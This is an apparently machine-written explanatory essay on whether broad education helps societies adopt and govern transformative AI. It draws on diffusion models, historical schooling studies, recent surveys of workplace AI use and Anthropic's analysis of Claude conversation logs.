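# Broad Education and How Societies Adapt to Transformative AI

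## What is claimed for education, and what the terms mean

Broad education is good general education that reaches most of a population, in school and in adult life, as opposed to specialist training for a few. Governments usually pay for it because it helps the people who receive it earn a living and lead fuller lives. People also argue that it benefits society as a whole, and artificial intelligence (AI) has strengthened that argument. If AI changes work and politics quickly, a country where most people read well, reason with numbers and pick up new skills may cope better than one that relies on a small group of experts.

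The strongest form of the claim has four parts. Educated populations take up new technology sooner, because more people can judge whether a tool is worth its cost and work out how to fit it into a job. This narrows the adoption gap, which is the difference between the best technology available and the technology in use. Educated populations also use technology better. For example, a nurse who understands error rates will treat a chatbot's diagnosis differently from a nurse who doesn't. They lose less from disruption, since someone with general skills can change occupation more easily than someone who has learned only one task. And they hold officials and companies to account, because they follow public affairs and notice when they are being misled.

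None of this requires knowing what AI will be like in 2040, which nobody can predict well enough to plan a syllabus around. Literacy, numeracy and the habit of checking claims would probably help in most cases. Wiblin's *Making sense of long-term indirect effects* describes a more general form of the idea, the "better position hypothesis", which holds that improvements in wealth, health and education reliably make the future more promising. Wiblin thinks most people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, assume this without saying so. It is doubtful, though, that such improvements help reliably.

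### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that would bring about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition appeared in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Because readers kept underestimating how large such a change would be, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those that followed the Black Death, the two world wars and the later "industrial revolutions" that business writers describe. An AI boom that only matched the arrival of the personal computer would fall far short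 of this definition.

The definition specifies how large the change must be but not what kind of change it is. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), complained that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. This vagueness matters for education because a definition that covers so many possible futures does not imply any particular curriculum.

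Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. The term describes what a machine can do, whereas transformative AI describes what happens to society. A country could have access to AGI and change slowly because its firms and hospitals had not learned to use it. Conversely, AI that fell well short of AGI could still transform an economy if it did enough of the right work.

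By late 2026 AI does some intellectual work better than any person and other work rather badly. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it with the company's model Claude, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that specialists in computer-checked proof certified it a day later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates them by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that they complete half the time. On its original set of tasks that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,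 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes public models as improving fast at the work that goes into AI research and becoming harder to measure. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America also reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that the tasks it can handle in real, messy work are much shorter than the benchmarks imply. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did up to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

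### Four things "education" can mean

Researchers often measure one kind of education and draw conclusions about another. Years of schooling are the easiest to count. Censuses have recorded them for generations, so most historical evidence relies on them, but a year in a school where the teacher seldom turns up counts as much as a year in an excellent one. Foundational skills, meaning reading, mathematics and scientific reasoning, are closer to what people care about. They are measured by tests such as PISA, a survey of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Two countries can keep children in school equally long and get very different scores.

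Adult learning covers courses, retraining and what people learn on the job. It matters more here than in most discussions of education because a child who starts school in 2026 will not reach the labour market until around 2040. *Introduction to “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens the papers of a September 2025 conference at Stanford, describes leading laboratories and researchers as converging on the view that AI could match human thinking in virtually all fields within a decade, with some expecting it in under five years. If these forecasts are thirty years too early, schools matter most. But if they are even roughly right, better primary schools will come too late for nearly everyone who has to live through the change as a worker or a voter, and only adult learning can reach those people in time.

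AI literacy is knowing what AI systems can and cannot do, how to check their output, and when not to use them. Of the four, it has the shortest record and goes out of date fastest. A lesson about the typical mistakes of a 2023 chatbot is of little use with a 2026 one. AI literacy also depends on foundational skills. Someone who cannot follow a rental contract cannot tell whether an AI's summary of it is right, even if they have often been warned about AI errors.

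### Using, governing and benefiting

Adaptation to AI has three parts: how well a society uses the technology, how well it governs it, and how widely it spreads the benefits. A society can do well at one and badly at another. A country might put AI into every office while nearly all the income from it goes to the owners of a few companies, or it might write careful laws and hardly use the technology. Success at one part may even make another harder, for example if firms adopt new systems faster than regulators can understand them.

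Evidence for one part is therefore not evidence for the others. If a study shows that farmers with more schooling plant a new variety of seed sooner, that is some evidence about use, but not about whether those farmers would vote for sensible rules on seeds or whether their labourers would get any of the profit.

Researchers measure each part differently. For use, they look at who adopts a tool and what they achieve with it. For benefits, they often look at the college wage premium, how much more graduates earn than workers without a degree. Economists usually give it as a difference in log wages, so a premium of 0.5 means that graduates earn about 65 per cent more. They compare such figures with AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or greatly speed up. Both draw on the idea of human capital, the knowledge and skills that make a person more productive.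 The Stanford conference volume describes a shift from an economy limited by human intelligence to one in which intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. Schooling could lose much of its market value in such an economy and still be worth having for the sake of good government.

Governing is the hardest part to measure. It includes making and enforcing rules, preventing misuse (the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm) and restraining whoever controls the most powerful systems. An educated public may have little influence over rulers who can rely on income from AI instead of taxing people's work, much as rentier states rely on oil.

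### Broad and targeted interventions

Education entered thinking about the very long-term future through a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that what matters most, in expectation, is the general course that humanity's descendants follow over millions of years or more. He distinguished two ways that people alive today could try to affect that course. Broad interventions rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail, while targeted interventions aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. He treated the two as ends of a spectrum and put teaching children to be good stewards of the future somewhere in the middle.

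Beckstead's example of a very broad intervention was better education for talented youth, but "broad" there means something different from "broad" in "broad education". A scholarship scheme for a thousand gifted teenagers is broad in his sense, because its benefits could come from anywhere, but it is not broad education, which has to reach most people. A campaign to teach every adult to recognise faked videos before an election would reach the whole population and still be fairly targeted.

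EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions* separates two things that the broad-narrow distinction combines: the number of steps between an action and its result, and the number of paths by which the result could come about. Schooling has many of both. The many paths are a strength, since a better-educated public might help through its inventions, its votes or its choice of careers, and if one of these fails the others remain. But the many steps are a weakness, because better teaching has to produce better skills, the skills have to last into adulthood, and people have to apply them to a problem their teachers did not foresee.

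In his talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) described a choice between preparing for particular pivotal challenges and raising humanity's capacity to meet a wide range of them. He imagined someone in 1500 who reads about a telephone in a novel and wants future people to communicate well over long distances. In his view, that person would do better to become a teacher than to sketch telephones. The philosopher Toby Ord replies that today's gravest risks come from technologies we can already name.

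Beckstead made only modest claims for education itself. He listed it with better science, better political systems and the spread of humanitarian values as something that could improve the world's course in many small, unpredictable ways. He also wrote that no one knew how broad or how targeted the best efforts would be. GCRI's *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*, an account of a lecture he gave to a research institute on global catastrophes, lists education with prosperity and less corrupt government as ways to make society more resilient. These are reasons to take the hypothesis seriously, but whether it is true is an empirical question.

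### Why the evidence is hard to read

Educated people tend to earn more, take up new tools earlier and vote more often than people with little schooling. They also tend to come from richer families, to have done well on tests before secondary school, and to live in places with good hospitals and honest courts. Any of these could explain part of the difference. Countries are even harder to compare. A competent government both builds schools and enforces contracts, so a country's success with a new technology may owe more to contract enforcement than to schooling. Causation can also run the other way, because families keep their children in school longer where new technology creates well-paid jobs for graduates.

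A degree may signal ability without creating any. The economist Michael Spence gave this argument its standard form in 1973. Suppose some workers produce 2 units a day and others produce 1, and employers cannot tell them apart. A degree teaches nothing useful and is tedious to get. For the less able worker, the tedium is as bad as losing 1.5 units of pay a day, and for the more able worker, 0.75. Employers pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to anyone without. The more able worker takes the degree, since 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 is better than 1. The less able worker does not, since 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 is worse. Employers are then right to pay graduates twice as much as everyone else, even though education has made nobody more productive.

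Few economists think real schooling teaches nothing useful, and a surgeon's training plainly does. But to the extent that the signalling view is right, sending more people to university helps each of them compete for jobs while adding little to what the country can do. The same doubt applies outside the labour market. If patient, conscientious people are more likely both to finish a degree and to read up on a ballot measure, graduates will look like better citizens even if university did nothing to make them so.

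Studying changes in the school-leaving age avoids some of this. In April 1947 Britain raised the leaving age from 14 to 15. A child born in March 1933 could leave at 14, but one born a month later had to stay another year. On average the two groups had the same sort of parents and the same abilities, and they grew up in the same country. If people born just after the cut-off did better in later life than people born just before it, the extra schooling is the most likely reason.

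Many children would have stayed on anyway, so the law raised average schooling by less than a full year. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised the average by half a year and that the later-born group earned 3 per cent more in middle age. Dividing 3 by 0.5 gives a gain of 6 per cent for each additional year of schooling. Researchers can do the same calculation for voting or computer use. The method also weakens the signalling explanation, because once the law keeps nearly everyone in school until 15, staying until then no longer shows that a pupil is diligent.

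The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed at the same cut-off, and the result applies only to people whose behaviour the law affected. In 1947 those were teenagers who would otherwise have left school at 14. The effect of an extra year of school on them is a poor guide to the value of a university course or of retraining at 45.

Comparing people by birth date is less suited to testing the claim about whole societies, because it misses benefits that both groups share. If a better-educated generation elects better governments, everyone gains, including people born a month too early to have had the additional year of school. The comparison would then find no difference between the groups, even if the reform had done a great deal of good. To detect such gains, researchers have to compare regions or countries that changed their laws at different dates, which brings back many of the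 differences in wealth and institutions that the birth-date comparison had removed.

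## How education speeds the spread of new technology

Economists have worked for sixty years on the claim that educated people adopt new technology sooner. Its standard form comes from Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966), which argues that education matters most in work that keeps changing. Someone who runs a power saw does much the same thing every year, but a farm or factory manager has to decide which new methods are worth trying. Nelson and Phelps objected to the way growth theorists usually counted an educated worker as equal to some larger number of uneducated ones. That approach implied that another year of school would keep raising output forever, even if nobody invented anything again.

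Nelson and Phelps drew their evidence from American agriculture. Farmers with more schooling adopted profitable innovations earlier, apparently because they could follow the farm journals and tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer with little schooling was prudent to wait until a better-educated friend had made money from a new method. Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of the pattern might be spurious, since progressive and prosperous farming families could also afford more schooling for their children.

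### The model

Let T be the best technology available, meaning the level that everyone would use if new ideas spread instantly. Scientists and inventors push T up at a constant rate λ. Let A be the technology in actual use and h the level of education. Nelson and Phelps assumed that

(dA/dt)/A = Φ(h) × (T − A)/A

The left side is the growth rate of technology in use. On the right, (T − A)/A is the adoption gap as a proportion of A, and Φ(h) is the speed at which people close it, which rises with education. A country far behind the frontier can grow faster than one close to it because it has more to copy.

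If A grows faster than T, the gap shrinks, which slows A's growth. If A grows more slowly than T, the gap widens, which speeds A's growth up. The process therefore settles only when A grows at the same rate as T, which is λ. Setting A's growth rate to λ gives λ = Φ(T − A)/A, so the steady gap is (T − A)/A = λ/Φ. Adding 1 to both sides gives T/A = (Φ + λ)/Φ, and therefore A/T = Φ/(Φ + λ).

If the frontier advances at 2 per cent a year and Φ is 0.04, then A/T is 0.04/0.06, or 0.67, so the country uses technology two-thirds as good as the best. If better education doubles Φ to 0.08, the ratio rises to 0.80. If the frontier instead advances at 10 per cent a year, the same doubling raises the ratio from 0.29 to 0.44.

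| Growth of the frontier (λ) | Speed of adoption (Φ) | Steady gap (λ/Φ) | Technology in use as a share of the best (A/T) | Years behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 11 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 2.50 | 0.29 | 13 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 8 |

Doubling Φ raises the technology in use by 20 per cent with the slow frontier and by 56 per cent with the fast one. Education saves fewer years of delay when technology moves quickly (about four, against nine), but each year of delay leaves a society much further behind. If λ is zero, everyone catches up eventually and education has no lasting effect on A. The larger effect with a fast frontier is the main reason for thinking that education might become more valuable in a period of rapid AI progress.

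In this model, education permanently raises the level of output but does not change its long-run growth rate, which matches the frontier's. In the slow case, growth jumps from 2 to 4 per cent a year when Φ doubles, then drifts back to 2 per cent as the gap narrows. About half of the eventual gain arrives within seven years. Nelson and Phelps took the frontier's growth as given, so a theory in which educated people also invent things would allow a larger effect.

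They also gave a reason for public funding of education. When someone tries a new technique, imitators learn whether it works without paying for that information. If education makes more people willing to go first, society gains more from it than the educated people themselves do.

Theodore Schultz, an economist known for work on poor farmers, gave a broader account in *Value of the ability to deal with disequilibria* (1974), which he developed into an article the next year. A disequilibrium, in his sense, arises when people's old way of dividing up their land, money and time is no longer the best one. Schultz thought that farmers in traditional agriculture faced few disequilibria because they had worked with the same tools and crops for generations. They already made good use of what they had, so schooling could add little. Modernisation keeps changing prices and methods, so people have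 to notice each change, work out what it means for them and adjust. Schultz thought much of the economic value of schooling lay in helping people do this quickly and well. His account covers more than the adoption of new technology, since a worker whose trade is disappearing also faces a disequilibrium.

### Factories and farms

If education helps people cope with new technology, then industries with newer machines should employ more educated workers. *The Comparative Advantage of Educated Workers in Implementing New Technology* (Bartel and Lichtenberg, 1985) tested this using data on 61 American manufacturing industries in 1960, 1970 and 1980. When an industry's equipment became newer, the share of its labour costs going to workers educated beyond high school rose. The link was stronger in industries that spent heavily on research, where new equipment is more likely to contain new technology.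 The age of the buildings made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that industries were just moving to places with younger workers.

The effect was modest. In 1980 the average machine in the wood-container industry was 8.7 years old, and the more educated workers received 31 per cent of labour costs. In electronic components the figures were 5.2 years and 43 per cent. Bartel and Lichtenberg estimated that equipment age accounted for only 18 per cent of the difference in the educated workers' share. They took no position on whether school made these workers better learners or whether good learners stayed in school longer, so the signalling problem remains.

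Bartel and Lichtenberg distinguish adopting a technology from implementing it. A few managers decide to buy a machine, but a whole workforce has to learn to run it, and at first nobody knows how. As people gain experience, the work becomes routine and employers can hire less educated staff. Bartel and Lichtenberg cite two examples from the 1960s. Many early computer programmers had doctorates in mathematics, but within a few years firms were hiring high-school graduates. Chemical engineers had to constantly watch the vats in which transistor crystals grew, until the process improved enough for less educated workers to take over. Demand for educated workers may therefore be highest in a technology's early years.

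Indian farming in the Green Revolution provides a cleaner test. In the late 1960s new high-yielding seeds became available across India, but they suited the soil and climate of some areas much better than others. Because farmers had no control over this, *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1996) could compare the value of schooling in places where technology changed quickly and places where it hardly changed. The study followed the same households over eleven years. A later survey, *Microeconomic Approaches to Development* (Rosenzweig, 2010), reports the results. Before the new seeds, farmers with primary schooling made about 10 per cent more profit than farmers without it who had similar land and other assets. By the end of the period, they made 40 per cent more in the states with the most technical change. The difference did not change in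 areas that the seeds did not suit.

Schooling paid more where λ was higher, which is close to what Nelson and Phelps predicted. Signalling does not easily explain this, because a farmer's profit depends on the crop, not on an employer's opinion of his certificates. The farmers had not learned about the new seeds at school, and educated farmers did no better than others in their first season with them. Their advantage appeared after some use and then faded as everyone gained experience, so they seem to have learned faster from the same trials.

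Primary schooling produced the gain, and further schooling added little. The gain went to people who made decisions about farming. Families who farmed their own land responded to the new seeds by sending more of their children to school, but landless labourers' families did not, perhaps because their children were unlikely ever to decide which seeds to plant. Labourers' wages did rise as farming improved, so they benefited without needing the education.

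In an experiment in Kenya, however, Esther Duflo and colleagues gave randomly chosen farmers a fixed dose of subsidised fertiliser, and educated farmers earned no more from it than uneducated ones did. Rosenzweig thinks this is consistent with the earlier result. The Kenyan farmers had little to work out, because the seeds were familiar and the experimenters had chosen the amount of fertiliser. He concludes that schooling helps when a new technology has a large but uncertain payoff that people can discover only by using it, when people can lose a lot by using it badly, or both.

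### A schooled population or a knowledge elite

None of these studies shows whether a society needs many educated people or a few very well educated ones. In the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models, h is the average education of "those in a position to innovate", which could mean every farmer in a country or a few dozen mill owners.

Most historians of the British Industrial Revolution think that formal schooling contributed little to it, but countries that copied Britain's new technology may have needed different skills from those needed to invent it. Becker, Hornung and Woessmann (2011), in *Education and Catch-Up in the Industrial Revolution*, tested this on Prussia, which had some of the best schools in the world and began to industrialise in the mid-1830s. They assembled records for 334 counties in 1816, 1849 and 1882. Because factories can also change schooling, they used only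 the differences in schooling that went back to 1816, before factories could have caused them.

Counties with more elementary and middle schooling later had more industrial employment. The effect was strong in metals and in a group of other industries including paper, rubber and food. It was weak in textiles, where new machines differed less from old ones and employers used more child labour. Upper-secondary and higher education had no significant effect. This fits the theory well, since basic schooling mattered most where the technology was least familiar.

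The Prussian finding may not hold up, however. Jeremy Edwards (2018), in *A replication of 'Education and catch-up in the Industrial Revolution'*, reproduced the main results exactly but argued that the method behind them fails. The method works only if schooling in 1816 was unrelated to anything else that later helped a county industrialise. Edwards found several influences on industrialisation that were correlated with early schooling but missing from the original analysis. Once he included them, the estimated effect of education on overall industrialisation was negative in the first half of the century and close to zero in the second. Becker and colleagues had acknowledged that their method could not establish causation beyond doubt. They still found a positive effect after removing every fixed difference between counties, but this would not remove regional influences that grew stronger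 over time. Prussia is now weak evidence for the benefits of mass schooling, much weaker than the evidence from Indian farms.

In France, by contrast, cities with more subscribers per head to the *Encyclopédie* grew faster once the country began to industrialise, according to the abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015). Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer used subscriptions to this eighteenth-century compendium of knowledge to measure how many people in each city took an interest in science and technology. More literate cities were more developed at any given time, but literacy did not predict growth. A survey of French firms from the 1840s suggests why cities with more subscribers grew faster, because firms there were more productive in innovative industries.

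Carillo (2024), in *Human capital composition and long-run economic growth*, tries to reconcile the two cases with a division of labour in which highly educated people invent and a large group of moderately educated people put the inventions to use. Early inventions needed few moderately educated people. Ley farming, in which a farmer rests a field under grass to restore the soil, took some sophistication to devise, but a farmer only had to know which grass to sow. Carillo argues that adoption depends more on mass education as technology becomes more complex, and that a country with brilliant scientists and a poorly educated workforce will be slow to benefit from its own discoveries.

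France does not fit this neatly, because it was copying Britain too, and its elite seems to have helped firms use new technology as well as invent it. Who makes the decisions may matter more. In a cotton mill, an owner and an engineer chose the machines and set them up, and the workers followed instructions. On Indian farms, each household chose its own seed and had to work out how to grow it. If so, the case for broad education is strongest for technologies that millions of people have to judge for themselves, and weakest for those that a few specialists can install for everyone. General-purpose AI includes both kinds, such as a chatbot that a clerk uses at work and a system that a bank runs out of its customers' sight.

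### Years of schooling and measured skills

Comparisons between countries should show whether these effects add up for a whole economy. In *The role of human capital in economic development*, Benhabib and Spiegel (1994) first tested the view that Nelson and Phelps had criticised, that schooling is an input like machinery. If it is, countries that add schooling should grow. In 78 countries between 1965 and 1985, income grew where capital grew, but growth in schooling had no detectable effect, and most estimates of that effect were slightly negative.

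Benhabib and Spiegel then replaced the growth of schooling with its average level, as the Nelson and Phelps model suggests. At first this explained economic growth no better, because well-schooled countries tend to be rich already and have less to copy, which hides any advantage schooling gives them in copying. When they compared countries that had started with similar incomes, more schooling went with faster growth. They estimated that a country with twice the schooling of another, but the same starting income and the same growth in capital and labour, would have ended the twenty years about 9 per cent richer. The benefit came through catching up among the poorest third of countries, while there was some sign that it came through a country's own innovation among the richest third.

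Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, questioned their earlier model's result that every country ends up growing as fast as the frontier however little education it has. They considered a version in which a very large gap makes technology harder to copy, perhaps because the latest methods require skills and equipment that a poor country lacks. The growth of A from copying is then Φ(1 − A/T), which can never exceed Φ. If a country invents nothing itself, the steady ratio is A/T = 1 − λ/Φ, but when Φ is smaller than λ the country keeps falling further behind. With the frontier advancing at 2 per cent a year, the values of Φ used earlier give ratios of 0.50 and 0.75. At 10 per cent, both countries fall further behind each year, even though the better-educated one has twice the Φ of the other.

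Data for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fitted this version better. Benhabib and Spiegel estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States in productivity. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Benhabib and Spiegel did not present this as a formal test, because they had estimated the threshold from the same data. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because Americans had become better educated, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. If AI made the technological frontier move several times faster, the threshold would presumably be much higher, and countries that now seem safely above it might fall below it.

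Lant Pritchett's "Where Has All the Education Gone?" (2001) reported that when countries increased their schooling, output per worker did not rise over the next five or ten years, and sometimes fell. *Education and Growth* (Breton and Siegel Breton, 2016) reviews the attempts to explain this. Alan Krueger and Mikael Lindahl blamed poor data, because average schooling changes so slowly that over five years the errors in the records can be as large as the change itself. Other researchers have since corrected many of the records, but a 2014 study that used the improved figures still found no effect or a negative one.

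Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann replied that Pritchett and others should have measured what pupils learn instead of how many years they spend in school. Using scores on international mathematics and science tests, Hanushek and Woessmann found that countries with higher scores grew faster, and that years of schooling no longer helped to explain growth once they accounted for scores. This fits the theory of adoption. The ability Nelson and Phelps had in mind is the kind a farmer needs to read a seed company's leaflet and judge its claims, and six years of bad lessons may not provide it.

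Breton and Siegel Breton doubt that school quality hides the effect of extra years of schooling within a country, because quality differs greatly between countries but changes slowly within any one of them. They also point out that test scores partly reflect families and private tutoring, which a government cannot easily reproduce by reforming its schools. They argue instead that the effect is delayed, because workers with more schooling learn more from experience and the benefit grows over a career. They estimate that in 98 countries between 1980 and 2005, one more year of schooling raised GDP by about 3 per cent in the first five years and by 7 per cent on average over forty years.

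The two explanations are compatible, and the first matters more for policy. The Indian results show that years of schooling can be quite valuable when children learn something in them. But a government that fills more classrooms without improving foundational skills has little reason to expect faster adoption. The delay also strengthens the worry that better schools will come too late to help societies adapt to AI.

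### A technology that explains itself

All these studies concern technologies that could not answer questions. A farmer who cannot read the leaflet that comes with a bag of seed, for example, has to find someone who can. An AI system can explain how to use it in the user's own language, at a level they can follow, and keep explaining until they understand. If that is enough to get people started, Φ may depend much less on h than it used to.

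In the model, when education rises by 1 per cent, the percentage rise in technology in use is the percentage rise in Φ, the rate of adoption, multiplied by λ/(Φ + λ), where λ is the rate at which the frontier advances. With Φ at 0.04, the multiplier is 0.33 when the frontier advances at 2 per cent a year and 0.71 when it advances at 10 per cent, so education raises technology in use by more in the faster economy. That advantage would disappear if AI made Φ less than half as responsive to education. It would also disappear if AI left the responsiveness unchanged but helped everyone to adopt faster, raising Φ to 0.20 for the whole population, because the multiplier in the faster economy would then fall to 0.33.

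Rosenzweig's two conditions give some idea of what education would still contribute. AI can reduce uncertainty about whether a tool is worth trying, and an assistant that chose the fertiliser dose itself would put a farmer in much the same position as the Kenyan farmers, whose schooling made no difference to their profits. AI is less likely to prevent costly mistakes, because it can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and asking it to explain further may only produce a better argument for the mistake. Bartel and Lichtenberg's distinction also still holds, since a firm can buy access to a model in an afternoon and then spend years working out which jobs to give it and who should check the results. The programmers and the crystal growers had time to make their new technology routine, but people who use AI may not if every few months a different system replaces the one they have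 learned. Education could then lose most of its influence over who starts using AI but still have considerable influence over who uses it well.

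## Who uses AI, and who uses it well

Graduates use AI at work much more than other workers do, as we would expect from the research on farmers and factories. The difference might come from what graduates learned, the jobs they hold or the firms that hire them, and only the first is a direct argument for more education. Price is not the main reason, since anyone with an internet connection can use a basic chatbot for free.

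### Education, jobs and employers

Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them from the first half of 2024. Twelve per cent used generative AI in their jobs, meaning AI that produces text, code or images on request. National rates ranged from under 3 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use has grown a lot since then, but the survey is still useful for comparing workers.

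In the fifth of occupations least exposed to AI, 1.5 per cent of workers used it, compared with nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth. Henseke found that use rose more steeply with exposure among workers who had tertiary education (a degree or another qualification above secondary school), did many abstract tasks such as solving unfamiliar problems, or had a say in decisions at their workplace.

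"Steeper" means that the gap in AI use between workers with and without tertiary education is wider in more exposed occupations. Among cleaners, neither group is likely to use AI. Among accountants, both are more likely to, but the increase is larger for those with tertiary education. The gap grew by 3.8 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, or by 2.7 points once Henseke also controlled for abstract work, influence at the workplace and several other factors. Some of the apparent effect of education therefore comes from the kind of job that educated people get.

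Across countries, however, the link was steepest where many people worked at a computer nearly all the time. Among countries with similar computer use, the link was steeper in those with more workplace training, but not in those with more graduates. Henseke concludes that educated workforces adopt AI because they use computers, not because of education itself. This conclusion may understate education's role, because a country needs educated people to fill its computer-based jobs, and holding computer use constant removes whatever education contributed through those jobs. The comparison also covers only 35 countries, which is too few to settle the question.

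Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, attribute most of the difference in AI use between American and European workers to their employers. They surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in early 2026, when 43 per cent of American workers and 32 per cent of European ones used generative AI in their jobs. On average, the share using it was 25 percentage points higher among university graduates than among other workers. But differences in age, education and sex together explained only about 2 points of the average transatlantic gap of 10.9 points. Occupation, industry and firm size explained another 4. Adding whether a worker's employer encouraged AI use accounted for nearly all of the remaining gap. On its own, encouragement accounted for 80 per cent of the total gap.

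Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47 per cent used AI if their employer encouraged it and 10 per cent if not. Training in AI did not predict additional use after accounting for encouragement and tools. Bick and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Employers may encourage AI where staff already use it or where they expect staff to use it well, and people who like AI may be more likely to remember being encouraged, so the 80 per cent is not an estimate of how much of the gap European managers could close by encouraging AI use more.

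There is some causal evidence that the organisation matters. Schubert (2026) found in *Organizational Technology Ladders* that American firms that came under pressure to offer remote work during the pandemic later advertised more jobs involving generative AI. Before that, they had sought more technical and managerial staff, so the organisational explanation also depends partly on skills.

The two European findings conflict less than they seem to, because Henseke's is mainly about which people in similar jobs use AI, while *Mind the Gap* is about why countries differ. Education can raise a worker's chances of using AI even if management has more effect on a country's overall rate of use. Germany and France have well-educated workers but were among the three countries with the lowest use in the 2026 survey.

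A degree also isn't much of a guide to what any one person does. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed, and which of those they used AI for. The task explained 11 per cent of the variation in use. Adding education, age, sex and race raised this to 13 per cent, while allowing for stable differences between individuals raised it to 44 per cent. Such figures make group differences look smaller than they are. If half of all workers were graduates and their rate of AI use was 25 percentage points higher than everyone else's, having a degree would still explain only about 7 per cent of the variation. Even so, there are clearly many graduates who hardly use AI and many non-graduates who use it all the time.

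Workers in some occupations use AI far more or less than their exposure would predict. Based on exposure, 54 per cent of receptionists should have been using AI, but only 8 per cent were. Among construction equipment operators, the predicted share was 20 per cent and the actual share was 61 per cent, though some occupations in the survey had few respondents. Bick and colleagues suggest that people with more freedom in their work can experiment more easily, whereas clerical workers face set procedures and rules about confidential data.

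They also found signs that people learn by using AI. Enthusiasts would use it for everything, so to separate learning from enthusiasm, the researchers looked at how often other people used AI for the rest of a worker's tasks. Workers whose other tasks were well suited to AI were more likely to use it for a given task too. The estimates imply that using AI for 10 per cent more of one's other tasks raises the chance of using it for a given task by 5 to 7 percentage points. If that is right, an employer who encourages workers to use AI for some tasks can lead them to use it for others without further encouragement. Adoption could then speed up without any rise in education, which the Nelson and Phelps model does not allow for.

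### What the conversation logs show

Adoption surveys count people who use AI badly the same as people who use it well. The largest body of data on quality of use comes from AI companies' own logs. For the January report of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed a million Claude conversations from one week of November 2025. Claude estimated the years of schooling needed to understand each user's prompts and, separately, the answers. The two estimates were strongly correlated, at 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across American states. Anthropic infers that countries with more education may be better placed to benefit from AI, whatever their rate of adoption.

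The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. It compares averages for whole countries and states, and it describes prompts rather than the people who write them. A schoolboy who pastes in a physics paper, for example, has sent a hard prompt. Difficult questions also call for difficult answers, and a plain reply may best serve someone who asks plainly. Anthropic acknowledges that the pattern depends on how a company trains its model, and that another model might use simple language with everybody.

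Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and how long it took with AI. The ratio of the two gives a speed-up of about 9 times for prompts at high-school level and 12 times for those at college level. Claude judged that it succeeded at 66 per cent of college-level tasks and 70 per cent of those below high-school level. Anthropic reports that the speed-up is still larger for more demanding tasks after allowing for failures.

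Whether AI saves more time on harder work depends on how the saving is measured. A ninefold speed-up on easier work cuts an hour to 6 minutes 40 seconds, and a twelvefold speed-up on harder work cuts it to 5 minutes. If failed attempts save no time, the expected saving is roughly 62 per cent for the easier work and 61 per cent for the harder. Both measures compare tasks, so they don't show that a graduate would get more out of Claude than a non-graduate doing the same task, which an argument for education would have to show.

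Anthropic checked Claude's estimates against human ratings on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback, and it says only that the estimates point in the right direction. If Claude overlooks its own mistake, it records the task as a success. This probably happens more often with hard tasks, so 66 per cent may be too high. People also tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage. Across American states, the link between the schooling level of prompts and the amount of Claude use disappeared when Anthropic controlled for income and other differences.

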